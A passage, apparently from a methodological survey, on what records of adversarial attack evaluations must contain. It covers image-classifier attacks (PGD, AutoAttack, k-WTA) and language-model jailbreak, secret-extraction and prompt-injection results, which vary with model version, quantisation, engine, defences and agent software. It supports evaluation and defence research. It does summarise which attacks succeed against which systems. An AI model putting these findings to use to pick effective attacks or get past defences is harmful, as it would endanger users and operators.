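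A record should give both the step size and the number of steps. With ε = 8 and ten steps of 0.5, an attack that starts at the original image can move a value by at most 5, so it never uses its full budget. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, mention two defences whose designers tested them with only 7 and 10 steps. According to Carlini and colleagues, attacks at 8/255 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, though one case took a million. They suggest doubling the number of steps and checking whether the attack succeeds more often. A record can include both results. Pintor and colleagues automate a similar check, which marks the search as unfinished if the last ten steps contributed at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss.

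The record should also state which image the program returns. Pintor and colleagues found that PGD in four popular attack libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks) returned the last image of the search, even if only an earlier one had fooled the network, so the evaluation counted a successful attack as a failure.

Because the starting point is often random, the record must include the rule for choosing it, the number of restarts, and the seed (a number that makes a program's random choices repeatable). Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and got very similar final losses. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. This held up fairly well for their own CIFAR-10 network, whose reported accuracy under attack fell only from 47.04% to 44.04% when a much more varied attack was later used, but it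 was badly wrong for many other defences.

### AutoAttack

That more varied attack is AutoAttack. Croce and Hein built it because researchers kept choosing bad settings, so they removed the settings from the user's control. It combines four attacks:

- **Auto-PGD with cross-entropy**, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and accepts any wrong label.
- **Auto-PGD with the DLR loss**, which aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
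- **FAB**, which looks for the smallest change that crosses into another class, again for nine classes.
- **Square Attack**, a black-box attack that tries random changes and keeps those that help, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

Auto-PGD starts with a step size of 2ε and checks its progress at preset checkpoints. It halves the step size and continues from the best image so far if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving. The only remaining setting is the number of steps, which AutoAttack fixes at 100 per run.

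The four attacks run in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. This saves time, but in a stored breakdown, "broken by Square Attack" covers only the images that the other three missed. To learn how strong each attack is alone, researchers have to run it on every image.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks without random components. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for 48 of them, and the gap exceeded 10 points for 13. For the remaining network, its result was within 0.03 points of that from a PGD variant with 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

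A parameter-free attack still has parameters, but its name and version stand for them:

| Field | PGD (invented example) | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | cross-entropy | fixed |
| Step size | 2/255 | fixed rule |
| Steps per run | 50 | fixed |
| Restarts | 10 | fixed |
| Starting point | random within ε | fixed rule |
| Query limit | none beyond the steps | fixed |
| Seed | 0 | 0 |
| Library and version | must be named | must be named |
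| Variant | not applicable | must be named |

The variant needs its own field because Croce and Hein change AutoAttack for randomised defences. They average 20 gradients per step, leave out FAB and give Square Attack 1,000 iterations instead of 5,000 queries. Even for ordinary networks, they write in their introduction that each gradient-based attack gets five restarts, but later in the paper they give the cross-entropy attack none. A link to the exact code identifies the settings more reliably than the attack's name does.

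AutoAttack is still widely used, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench. But some researchers choose weaker attacks. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which compares many image classifiers, used single-step attacks and PGD because AutoAttack pushed nearly all networks without robust training below 10% accuracy, leaving little to compare. Most conclusions were the same under both protocols, but two training set-ups looked more robust only under the weaker one. Those differences weren't statistically significant, so they could be noise. Even so, readers need the attack field to know which protocol produced the improvement.

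### The k-winners-take-all case

The defence with the three scores is k-winners-take-all (k-WTA), by Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*. It keeps the k largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values are among the k largest, so the output jumps. As Xiao and colleagues intended, the gradient is then of little use for choosing the attack's next step.

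They reported 52.4% robust accuracy at ε = 0.031. Croce and Hein's results for each attack on its own show what was wrong with that figure:

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| None | 79.28% |
| FAB | 79.28% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 39.99% |
| Auto-PGD, DLR loss | 32.34% |
| Square Attack | 20.44% |
| All four (AutoAttack) | 18.50% |

FAB didn't succeed on any image. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, did best, although white-box attacks should do at least as well. Carlini and colleagues had already listed this pattern as a sign that a defence obscures its gradients instead of resisting attack.

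When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack on k-WTA with 30 random restarts instead of one, accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. They then added a reliability flag to AutoAttack, which prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points beyond what the gradient-based attacks achieved. In 2021, k-WTA was the only RobustBench entry that triggered it. A record should store this warning with the score, since without it readers can't tell that 18.50% is less reliable than other AutoAttack results. The absence of a warning is weaker evidence, because a defence that defeats all four attacks won't trigger the flag.

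The restarts also show why a small variation between seeds can mislead. Croce and colleagues repeated AutoAttack with four seeds on each of four robustly trained networks:

| Dataset and norm | Mean robust accuracy | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 62.82% | 0.016 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 78.80% | 0.000 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 28.84% | 0.018 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 25.31% | 0.010 |

A deviation of 0.018 points is less than two images in 10,000, so the seed can't explain a one-point gap between networks like these. But further restarts can still break more images even when the total barely changes between seeds. Suppose every image had a 20% chance of surviving each run of an attack. Over 10,000 images, the total would usually stay within a point of 20% whatever the seed, yet almost no image would survive all 30 of 30 runs. Totals alone can't reveal this, so each run needs an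 instance-level record of which images survived.

### One attack, many programs

Two people can also run the same attack with different code. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks, taken from six libraries and from the original authors. It kept the default settings almost everywhere and allowed each attack 2,000 passes through the network per image. A step usually takes one forward pass, which computes the network's output, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient, so 2,000 passes allow 1,000 steps. Some implementations use two backward passes per step, so the record should count passes as well as steps.

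Their measure is the quality of the attack, not the robustness of the network. For each network, they plot robust accuracy against ε and take the area A under the curve, where a smaller area means a better attack. They also draw the best curve that all the attacks achieve together. An attack's optimality is then:

$$\xi = \frac{\rho_0\varepsilon_0 - A_{\text{attack}}}{\rho_0\varepsilon_0 - A_{\text{best}}}$$

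Here ρ₀ is the accuracy without an attack, and ε₀ is the budget at which the best curve reaches zero. An attack that always matches the smallest known harmful change scores 100%, and one that finds nothing within ε₀ scores 0%. The published figures are averages over several networks. These are the results for Auto-PGD:

| Dataset and norm | Implementation | Optimality | Known difference |
|---|---|---|---|
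| CIFAR-10, ℓ1 | original | 90.9% | 1 starting point |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ1 | ART | 26% | 5 starting points |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 | AdvLib | 95.9% | DLR loss |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 | original | 36.2% | cross-entropy |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | AdvLib | 97% | DLR loss |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | original | 39.1% | cross-entropy |

The number of restarts is hard to interpret without the query limit. More restarts normally make an attack stronger, but in ART they made it weaker, because the extra runs used up the 2,000 allowed passes before the program had tried smaller budgets.

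The ImageNet gaps are harder to explain. Cinà and colleagues point to the default loss, but the original and AdvLib versions scored about the same on CIFAR-10 under ℓ2 and ℓ∞. A researcher who had compared the two versions only on CIFAR-10 would have considered them interchangeable. Cinà and colleagues also found coding errors that made some attacks crash, but these do less harm to a collection of results because a crash produces no score.

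The version number of an attack library matters because fixing a bug can change a benchmark result. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) sets a rule that other libraries could copy. The first part of the version number goes up whenever a bug fix changes a benchmark result, and researchers should compare only results that share that first part. Old versions are also needed to run old code. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, selected 211 papers on image defences with public code and got the defences of only 46 to run. The others often failed because their code depended on outdated libraries. Attacks on language models have similar problems. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) attributes much of the gap between rebuilt attacks and the originals to small mismatches in implementation.

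### The 2019 checklist

Most lists of what to report about an attack go back to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, in which Carlini and colleagues collected mistakes they had seen in published evaluations. They ask researchers to report every attack setting and explain how they chose it. That explanation shows whether the researchers tuned the attack to the defence being tested or kept the default settings.

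Many items are tests that a researcher passes or fails. A collection of results gains more from the numbers behind each test:

| Item on the checklist | What a record can store |
|---|---|
| Doubling the steps doesn't help the attack | accuracy at both step counts |
| Many steps beat a single step | accuracy under each attack |
| Black-box attacks do worse than white-box ones | accuracy under each attack |
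| Random starting points don't change the result | starting rule, restarts and accuracy for each |
| Researchers combine attacks image by image | outcome per image and attack |

A later version of *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) answers the checklist item by item in an appendix. Under adaptive attacks, it lists two general-purpose attacks, PGD and Carlini–Wagner, alongside one designed for the paper's own model. A record containing only "adaptive attacks: yes" would not show which attack was designed for the model.

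Carlini and colleagues warned against such use, calling the items "neither necessary nor sufficient" and noting that some of the strongest known defences don't satisfy them all. Croce and Hein found that papers could overestimate robustness even when their authors tried to follow the advice. They concluded that the field needed a test that works without tuning, though other researchers concluded nearly the opposite.

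### Standard attacks or adaptive ones?

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen defences from leading conferences, a month before AutoAttack appeared. Almost all the defences' designers had tried adaptive attacks, but many had reused one that worked on an earlier defence. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and always need tuning to the defence.

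A standard attack may not give a tight upper bound on true robust accuracy, but it puts every defence through the same test. An adaptive attack can give a tighter bound, but the result then also depends on the skill and patience of whoever designed it. If defence A keeps 30% accuracy under a well-designed adaptive attack and defence B keeps 40% under a less thorough one, B isn't necessarily more robust.

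Standard attacks can also rank defences incorrectly. The "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence kept 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack but only 11% under the corrected adaptive attack. The AutoAttack result places it well above the network of Mądry and colleagues, which scored 44.04%, while the adaptive result places it well below. The 11% comes from a small sample, but the sample is large enough to show that the AutoAttack ranking is wrong. Croce and colleagues reduce this risk by excluding the kinds of defence whose robustness standard attacks most often overestimate, including randomised defences. This makes the remaining scores more comparable but leaves the excluded defences without scores.

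Language model research has revived the dispute. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. This is strong evidence against relying on fixed lists of old attack prompts. But Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they expected to work best on each defence and mostly kept that defence's own test procedure, so they warn that their results may not be comparable across defences.

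The adaptive attack is not always the stronger one, either. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Google DeepMind, 2025) tested three attacks on eight defences, with and without adapting the attacks to each defence. The adaptive version did at least as well in 16 of the 24 cases. In the other eight, prompts optimised on the undefended model worked better than prompts optimised on the defended one. A collection that replaced each standard result with the adaptive one would have made the defences look safer than they are in those eight cases.

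The word "adaptive" also covers very different amounts of effort, and Pintor and colleagues observe that the label is mostly a subjective judgment. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) reports that one defence stays robust under adaptive attack, partly because its complexity makes gradients hard to optimise. That could equally mean that the attack was too weak, as with k-WTA. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) improves comparability by running the same two adaptive attacks on its own defence and two rivals, and gives the worse result for each defence in a separate column. However, one of the attacks works by averaging out randomness, which the paper acknowledges doesn't remove the fixed bias its own defence relies on, so that attack is better suited to a randomised rival.

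A record should state what the attacker changed for this defence, which parts of the defence the attacker could see, and who designed the attack, instead of using a yes-or-no field for "adaptive". Who designed the attack matters because designers have less incentive to break their own defence.

The practical compromise is to store both values. Croce and colleagues record the standard AutoAttack result and the lowest accuracy that any evaluation has found. For the top CIFAR-10 network in their 2021 paper these were 66.58% and 66.56%, and for k-WTA they are 18.50% and 7.40%. The standard value allows a first comparison, and the lower one is the better estimate of what the defence withstands. If nobody has tried an adaptive attack, the second field should stay empty, because copying the standard value into it would favour defences that nobody has attacked adaptively.

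AI agents may soon change this dispute by making it possible to standardise adaptive attacks. Carlini, Rando and colleagues reported in early 2025 that their best agent broke 21% of real image defences on its own. A year later, *Claudini* (2026) reported that agents had invented white-box attacks on language models that beat more than 30 existing methods. It argues that surviving such an agent should be the minimum test for any new defence. Every defence could then face the same agent with the same computing budget. The record would need fields for the agent's model, version, instructions and budget, and a score from this year's agent would not be comparable with one from last year's.

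## What identifies the model and the test data?

A complete record of the attack is of little use if readers can't tell which network it ran against, or on which images. Names don't reliably identify either. On RobustBench's 2021 CIFAR-10 leaderboard, the first- and third-ranked models come from the same paper on data augmentation, with 66.58% and 64.64% accuracy under AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues list a different architecture (the layout of a network's layers) for each, and mark only the first as using extra training data. Someone who cites "the result" of that paper could mean either number.

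### Image classifiers

The surest way to identify an image classifier is to store its checkpoint, the file with its trained weights, or a hash of that file. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, and any change to a file almost certainly changes its hash. The checkpoint alone doesn't determine the score, because images are preprocessed before they reach the weights.

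Preprocessing matters most for ImageNet, because networks resize and crop its photographs differently. An attacker can change 150,528 values if the network takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, and 268,203 if it takes 299 by 299. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that attacks on networks with different input sizes aren't fully comparable, but they allow any resolution and treat it as a design choice, like the architecture. The ℓ∞ budget is the same for all networks and doesn't depend on the number of values.

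This is sensible for readers who want to choose a classifier, since the preprocessing comes with it. It is less helpful for readers who want to know whether a new training method works. A higher score may come from the resolution instead, so these readers need resolution and cropping in the key.

The software that prepares the images also has a small effect. Croce and colleagues found that the same ImageNet network's ordinary accuracy varied by up to 0.16 percentage points, or eight of the 5,000 test images, between versions of PyTorch and torchvision. They suspect the resizing code and now use one fixed version of each library, though they don't expect the ranking to change.

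The leaderboard marks networks that used extra training data because, according to Croce and colleagues, such data gives a clear advantage. This yes-or-no mark can still mislead, since the third-placed network has no mark but, according to a note, trained on additional synthetic images. A list of everything used in training would be more informative.

### Normal and adversarial training

Two collections of results cover the same 6,466 architectures on the same datasets but differ on which ones are robust. The architectures come from NAS-Bench-201, a standard set for research on automated network design. Each is built from a small block with six connections, each performing one of five operations. That gives 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, of which 6,466 are distinct.

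In *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023) attacked existing versions of these networks that had gone through ordinary training. Among networks with the same number of weights, average accuracy under attack ranged from 20% to 41%, so the architecture seemed to matter a great deal. In *Robust NAS Under Adversarial Training*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) retrained all the architectures on attacked images, using three datasets and three random seeds, which took about 107,000 GPU hours. An architecture's name therefore matches nine sets of weights in their collection alone.

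Wu and colleagues then checked whether the two collections rank the architectures in the same order on CIFAR-10. A rank correlation of 1 means identical order, and 0 means no relation:

| Accuracy compared between the collections | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| No attack | 0.977 |
| Single-step attack, 8/255 | 0.931 |
| PGD, 8/255 | 0.382 |

They warn that an architecture that looks robust in the collection of Jung and colleagues may not be robust after adversarial training. The collections also differ in how well ordinary accuracy predicts robustness to PGD. The correlation is 0.985 with adversarial training and only 0.322 with normal training.

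The figure of 0.382 probably overstates the effect of training, because the attacks also differed. Jung and colleagues ran 40 steps of PGD and Wu and colleagues ran 20, with different step sizes. Strong attacks also leave normally trained networks with so little accuracy that they are hard to rank. The two collections largely agree under the single-step attack, which leaves more accuracy.

A search for one of these architectures with "CIFAR-10, PGD, 8/255" matches records in both collections, and their results may bear little relation to each other, so the key has to include the training regime. For adversarial training, the record should also include the attack and budget used in training, which for Wu and colleagues were seven steps of PGD at 8/255.

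### Versions of a language model

Developers of hosted chatbots often replace the weights behind a product name. In *Chasing Shadows* (2025), researchers gave OpenAI models a secret key and told them not to reveal it, then tried to extract it in 1,000 attempts using 16 kinds of attack. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed the key in 4.63% of attempts, and the January 2024 version in 16.11%. The gaps were smaller for other models. Three versions of GPT-4o ranged from 0.10% to 1.01%, or one to ten successes.

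Anyone who merges variants of a model's name has to keep the version number, because a later version can be less safe than an earlier one. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that two families of attack succeeded in 2.72% of attempts against Claude Fable 5 and 8.19% against the newer Fable 5.1. Most of the change came from simple persuasion, which rose from 0.42% to 7.63%. Filing both models under "Claude Fable 5" would hide this difference.

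Even a dated identifier may not always refer to the same model. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment that measured how strongly the judgments of GPT-4o (the 6 August 2024 version) influenced an AI agent's preferences. The average influence was 1.176 in May 2026 and exactly zero in all eight runs in June, with the same protocol and identifier. The paper concludes that OpenAI must have updated the model without announcing it. That is possible, but a fault in the test software could also produce an exact zero in every run, and this is a single case.

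*Silent Updates* (2026) also points out that after a silent update, the model named in compliance documents may not be the one that users get. A record should therefore give the date of the test as well as the full identifier. It should also keep the raw responses, because nobody can repeat a test after the provider has withdrawn the model. Grok-3 and Grok-4 became unavailable partway through the work on *TukaBench* (2026), a jailbreak benchmark for African languages, so the researchers could report only the results they already had.

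Models with downloadable weights are easier to identify, because hosting sites such as Hugging Face keep old versions and give each one a commit ID. The name alone is still not enough. Microsoft, for example, once updated Phi-3 mini without changing its name, though it published scores for both versions.

### The software that runs the model

Many people run language models in a compressed form. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. *Chasing Shadows* repeated the secret-key test on quantised models from two distributors, Ollama and TheBloke. These are some of the attack success rates:

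| Model and source | 2-bit | 4-bit | 8-bit | Not quantised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B, Ollama | 69.52% | 15.49% | 14.29% | 18.21% |
| CodeLlama 7B, TheBloke | 67.35% | 58.16% | 63.27% | 19.39% |
| Llama 2 7B, Ollama | 1.61% | 4.02% | 5.73% | 6.14% |
| Llama 2 7B, TheBloke | 13.88% | 29.59% | 6.64% | 11.22% |

A record for "CodeLlama 7B, 4-bit" could therefore hold 15% or 58%, although the two uncompressed versions are only about a point apart. Readers can't tell from the numbers alone whether the compression method, the prompt format or the serving software caused the gap. *Chasing Shadows* observes that heavily quantised models seem more vulnerable, but Llama 2 from Ollama had its lowest rate at 2 bits. So readers can't correct for a missing precision field by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

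A model can also handle a prompt safely at one numerical precision but not at another. *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models* (2026) presents a program that searches for such prompts. An evaluation at only one precision would miss many of them.

The weights also need an inference engine, the program that loads them and generates text. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran the same models on five popular engines and a reference implementation. They kept the weights, prompts and hardware the same and set the temperature to 0, which makes the engine always pick the most probable next word. The success rate of jailbreaks against one small reasoning model, DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, still varied by 8.9 points between engines. Llama 3.1 8B resisted the same jailbreaks on every engine.

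To find causes, Pape and colleagues used school maths problems. The DeepSeek model solved 78.47% of them on the reference implementation and 61.87% on the engine Ollama. Ollama added a start-of-text marker that the researchers hadn't requested. It also applied a default penalty for repeating words, which hinders step-by-step reasoning. Removing the marker raised the score by 7.35 points, and switching off the penalty raised it by 11.67. Researchers can correct such defaults once they know about them. Rounding and the order of calculations caused smaller remaining differences, which had no consistent direction. Pape and colleagues didn't trace the jailbreak gap in the same way, so it may have other causes.

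An overall score can hide much of the disagreement. Ollama and the reference implementation gave different answers to 27.37% of the maths problems, but their scores differed by 16.6 points. In some other comparisons, individual answers differed even though the scores were equal. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the GPUs, and the number of requests processed together, can also change a model's responses.

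People who use a hosted model control even less. Some reach it through a routing service, which passes each request to one of several providers. Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026), in *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, sent sentences from British party manifestos through such a service 100 times each, at temperature 0, and asked the models to label each sentence's ideology. Depending on the model, 26% to 92% of sentences got the same label every time. On the researchers' own hardware, every label was reproducible. For five of the eight models, most of the variation arose within single providers, so naming the provider would not have solved the problem.

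This was text classification, and the variation may affect attack results less. In the comparison of hosted and local models mentioned earlier, the success rate changed by at most 1 to 3 points. But since labels can vary between identical requests, a borderline jailbreak may also succeed on one request and fail on the next.

Pape and colleagues recommend different fields for each kind of access:

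| Where the model runs | What to store |
|---|---|
| Own hardware | engine and version, exact weights file, precision, hardware, decoding settings, prompt template, optimisation settings |
| A provider's service | provider, exact model identifier, date, all request settings, any revision code that the service returns |
| A routing service | router and version, routing rule, provider and model chosen for each request, whether failed requests were retried or sent elsewhere |

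For hosted models, they advise repeating important tests and treating the results as valid only for their date.

### Prompts, decoding, filters and agents

Less probable words come up more often as the temperature rises. According to *The Great Pretender*, most papers on jailbreaks neither fix this setting nor report it, though it can have a large effect on an attack's success rate. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), the success rate of the LAA attack rose from 2% at temperature 0 to 20% at temperature 1. The paper notes that earlier studies tested LAA at 1, AutoDAN at 0.7 and PAIR at 0. If a table copies the published success rates of these three attacks, the differences between them may therefore be partly due to temperature.

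But temperature doesn't always matter this much. Chouldechova and colleagues found that with one response per prompt, the success rate hardly changed across decoding settings for Llama 2 13B Chat but rose more clearly for the 7B version. Temperature matters more when the attacker gets many attempts, because a higher temperature gives more prompts at least some chance of success.

Instructions that give the model a persona also affect the outcome, and their effect depends on temperature. For LAA, the success rates under different personas were furthest apart at temperature 0 and moved closer together as the temperature rose. For AutoDAN, the pattern was reversed. Researchers therefore can't assume that a persona's effect at one temperature will hold at another. The record needs the full text of the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's message. If researchers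 vary the prompt, as *Chasing Shadows* did by drawing from 1,000 versions, the record needs the set of versions and the rule for drawing from it.

When a hosted chatbot doesn't comply, the refusal may come from the model or from a separate safety filter. *UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark for models that work with both text and images, counts an error message or missing output as a refusal by the system, and a written refusal as one by the model. None of the open models it tested showed signs of a working filter, while the commercial ones did. A low attack success rate through a commercial service therefore isn't evidence that the weights alone would resist the attack. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), which measures how much safety filters contribute, avoids this problem by using open-weight models wherever a provider's hidden filter could explain the result.

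Defences matter even more for AI agents, which use tools and read material from strangers. A prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in such material, for example in a web page or an email. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested two models on 40 cases of this kind, with and without a defence called CaMeL:

| Model | No added defence | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25% | 2.5% |
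| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 5% |

If one lab tested GPT-4o mini with the CaMeL defence and another tested Llama without it, GPT-4o mini would look five times as safe as Llama, although it is the more vulnerable model when neither has the defence. The paper states that its results describe complete combinations of model and defence. CaMeL also reduced the share of tasks that GPT-4o mini completed under attack from 70% to 32.5%, a drop that the attack success rate doesn't measure.

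The record should list each layer of defence, with its version and settings, because "Defended: yes" can cover very different levels of protection. In *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), attacks succeeded on average 73.2% of the time without protection, 41.0% with a content filter, 23.4% when the prompt also separated trusted instructions from outside text, and 8.7% with the full set of defences.

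Results also vary with the agent software that connects the model to its tools. In *ClawSafety* (2026), attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 40.0% of the time in the agent program OpenClaw and 48.6% in another, Nanobot. Malicious "skill" files, which the agent trusts as instructions, were the most effective attack in OpenClaw, but in Nanobot emails succeeded more often (62.5%, against 50.0% for skill files).

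An agent's tools can change without any change to the agent. Many agents reach outside tools through servers that follow the Model Context Protocol standard. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) examined 8,900 of these servers that had more than one version. In 40.58% of them, the meaning or destination of a tool had changed at least once while every identifier stayed the same. Half of the servers that changed did so within a day. A list of tool names is therefore not enough to reproduce an agent test, but saved copies or hashes of the tool descriptions would at least reveal a change.

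### The test data

Researchers should identify test data by name, version and split, meaning the training, validation or test part of the dataset. If they use only some of the examples, they must also record which ones. ImageNet's usual test set has 50,000 images, too many for attacks that need a lot of computation, so Croce and colleagues drew 5,000 at random and published their IDs. Nobody could repeat the test from the description "5,000 random ImageNet images", and "the first 5,000" would depend on the order of the files.

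IDs can also fail. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) reran three language models, Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B, on fourteen benchmarks from HELM, a large public collection of evaluations. They compared their results with the official ones example by example. These were tests of general ability, not attacks, but lists of harmful requests can have the same problems.

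To pair up the examples, Batzner and colleagues computed a hash of each prompt together with its correct answer. This worked for 39 of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark. The other three all used the Entity-Matching benchmark, in which the model decides whether two shop listings describe the same product. The official run and the new one each had 1,000 examples with the same IDs, but none of the hashes matched.

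The cause was pandas, a common library for handling tables:

1. The benchmark's code builds a table of candidate pairs of products.
2. It draws 1,000 rows with a fixed random seed.
3. It numbers them by position.

A newer version of pandas ordered the rows differently, so the same files, seed and instructions selected different products under the same IDs. Anyone who matched the runs by ID would have compared answers to unrelated questions. The prompt hash prevented this, but one extra space in a prompt also changes the hash. If the text is stored with the hash, a researcher can tell a trivial edit from a different question.

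Another benchmark shows how a serving fault can look like a property of the model. On a reasoning test, the official records for Pythia contain only empty answers, all scored zero. The model had produced text, but each answer began with a line break, which the benchmark used as the signal to stop. In the new run, on different serving software, the answers weren't empty and some were correct. In a jailbreak test, this fault could make a model look perfectly safe if empty responses are counted as refusals. *0%, 45%, or 99%* counts them this way, which is reasonable when a provider's filter blocks the request but wrong when the software has cut off the answer.

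On a test of factual knowledge called WikiFact, the scores in the two runs agreed in about 92% of cases for all three models. Here the instructions set the temperature to 1, so some disagreement is normal. If example i has a probability pᵢ of success in each run, two independent runs agree on it with probability pᵢ² + (1 − pᵢ)². Batzner and colleagues show that the average over all examples is:

$$\bar p^{\,2} + (1-\bar p)^2 + 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p_i)$$

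Here p̄ is the average probability of success. If every example had a 4% chance of success, two runs would agree on 92.3% of them. The variance term raises agreement because very easy examples succeed in both runs and very hard ones fail in both. So a mismatch of 8% doesn't prove that the settings differed. In this case they did differ slightly, because the official records kept one answer per question and the new ones kept five.

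Changing the test cases can alter a result as much as changing the model. *The Devil is in the Context* used 40 original cases and 40 generated cases based on them. Without a defence, the success rate against GPT-4o mini was 0% on the original cases and 45% on the generated ones. GPT-4o mini looked safer than Llama on the original cases, where the success rate against Llama was 5%, but less safe on the generated ones.

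New versions of a benchmark cause the same problem. MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, measures how much jailbreaks raise the share of unsafe responses. The increase was 19.8 points in version 0.5 and 7.57 points in version 1.0. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) warns against reading this difference as great progress, because the models, prompts, attacks and evaluators had all changed.

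### Comparing figures from different developers

Developers publish attack results for their own models in system cards, the safety documents that accompany a release. Two developers' prompt-injection figures can be set side by side only if the cards show the same tasks, attack, number of attempts, agent software and safeguards. A third-party test with a single set-up shows how wrong a comparison can go without this information. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), researchers attacked seven agents on the same 1,024 tasks. They began with fixed injections and then adapted them to each agent, with up to 64 attempts per task. These are the success rates for two of the agents:

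| Model | Fixed injections | Adapted, all goals | Adapted, goals that change data in an application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% |

GPT-5.5 is about twice as vulnerable as Sonnet 5 on the adaptive test, but less vulnerable on the fixed injections. If OpenAI had published the 0.49% and Anthropic the 30.66%, each as its "prompt injection success rate", both numbers would be correct, but GPT-5.5 would look more than sixty times as safe as Sonnet 5.

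Some differences in configuration don't ruin a comparison. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of models from four developers, run for the research organisation FAR.AI. The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which work on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas. For each model, the paper gives the week of the test and the reasoning level, which sets how much the model thinks before it answers. Among 1,000 random combinations of known tricks, the testers found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

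Grok and Gemini ran at the high reasoning level throughout, while Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran at medium in the first round of screening. Timm and colleagues say that more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak. If so, the difference put Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a disadvantage and therefore can't explain why they did better.

The results from Timm and colleagues still can't replace a prompt-injection figure. They also found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, but they tested it as a chatbot without agent software, against attacks that didn't adapt to its answers. In *BrowseSafe++*, adapted injections succeeded on 65.23% of GPT-5.5's tasks.

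## What must a language model attack success rate record?

Because a chatbot's answers have no correct labels, researchers have to decide which requests are harmful, how many tries the attacker gets at each one and which answers count as successes. Changing any of these decisions can change the attack success rate for the same model by tens of percentage points.

### What the percentage estimates

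Chouldechova and colleagues treat an ASR as an estimate of a probability. To pin down which probability, they write out a threat model with three parts. An experiment only ever has a stand-in for each part:

| Part of the threat model | Meaning | Stand-in in an experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Success criteria, s | the ideal verdict on whether a response is undesirable, such as an expert's reading of the provider's policy | a judge |
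| Goal distribution, 𝒟 | all the harmful requests that the claim is about, and how often each occurs | a list of requests |
| Conditions, 𝒞 | the attacker's resources, information and constraints | the settings of one test |

For an attacker who sends each request once, the estimand is:

$$\alpha = \mathbb{P}_{P\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,s(L(P);P)=1\,\big]$$

Here P is a request drawn from the goal distribution, and L(P) is the system's response. Changing the number of attempts or the rule for combining them changes α.

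Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two attack success rates (ASRs) are comparable if they meet the requirements of conceptual coherence and measurement validity. Conceptual coherence means that it makes sense to compare the two estimands, the quantities the ASRs are meant to estimate. Measurement validity means that each ASR measures its own estimand accurately. A precise definition of success doesn't guarantee validity. If researchers defined a response as unsafe whenever it contained the word "hibiscus", they would all get the same count, but the count wouldn't measure safety.

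Results from identical procedures may not be comparable. If a developer trains a new model on the benchmark's questions, the test no longer measures the same thing for that model as it did for earlier ones. Results from different procedures can also be comparable. A test for toxic speech in Canada needs different procedures for English and French, but the results can still be compared if both follow the same definition of toxic speech. An index key can therefore find results that look comparable, but a person still has to check that they estimate the same quantity.

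### Repeated attempts

Suppose that each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so the attacker's chance of at least one success is:

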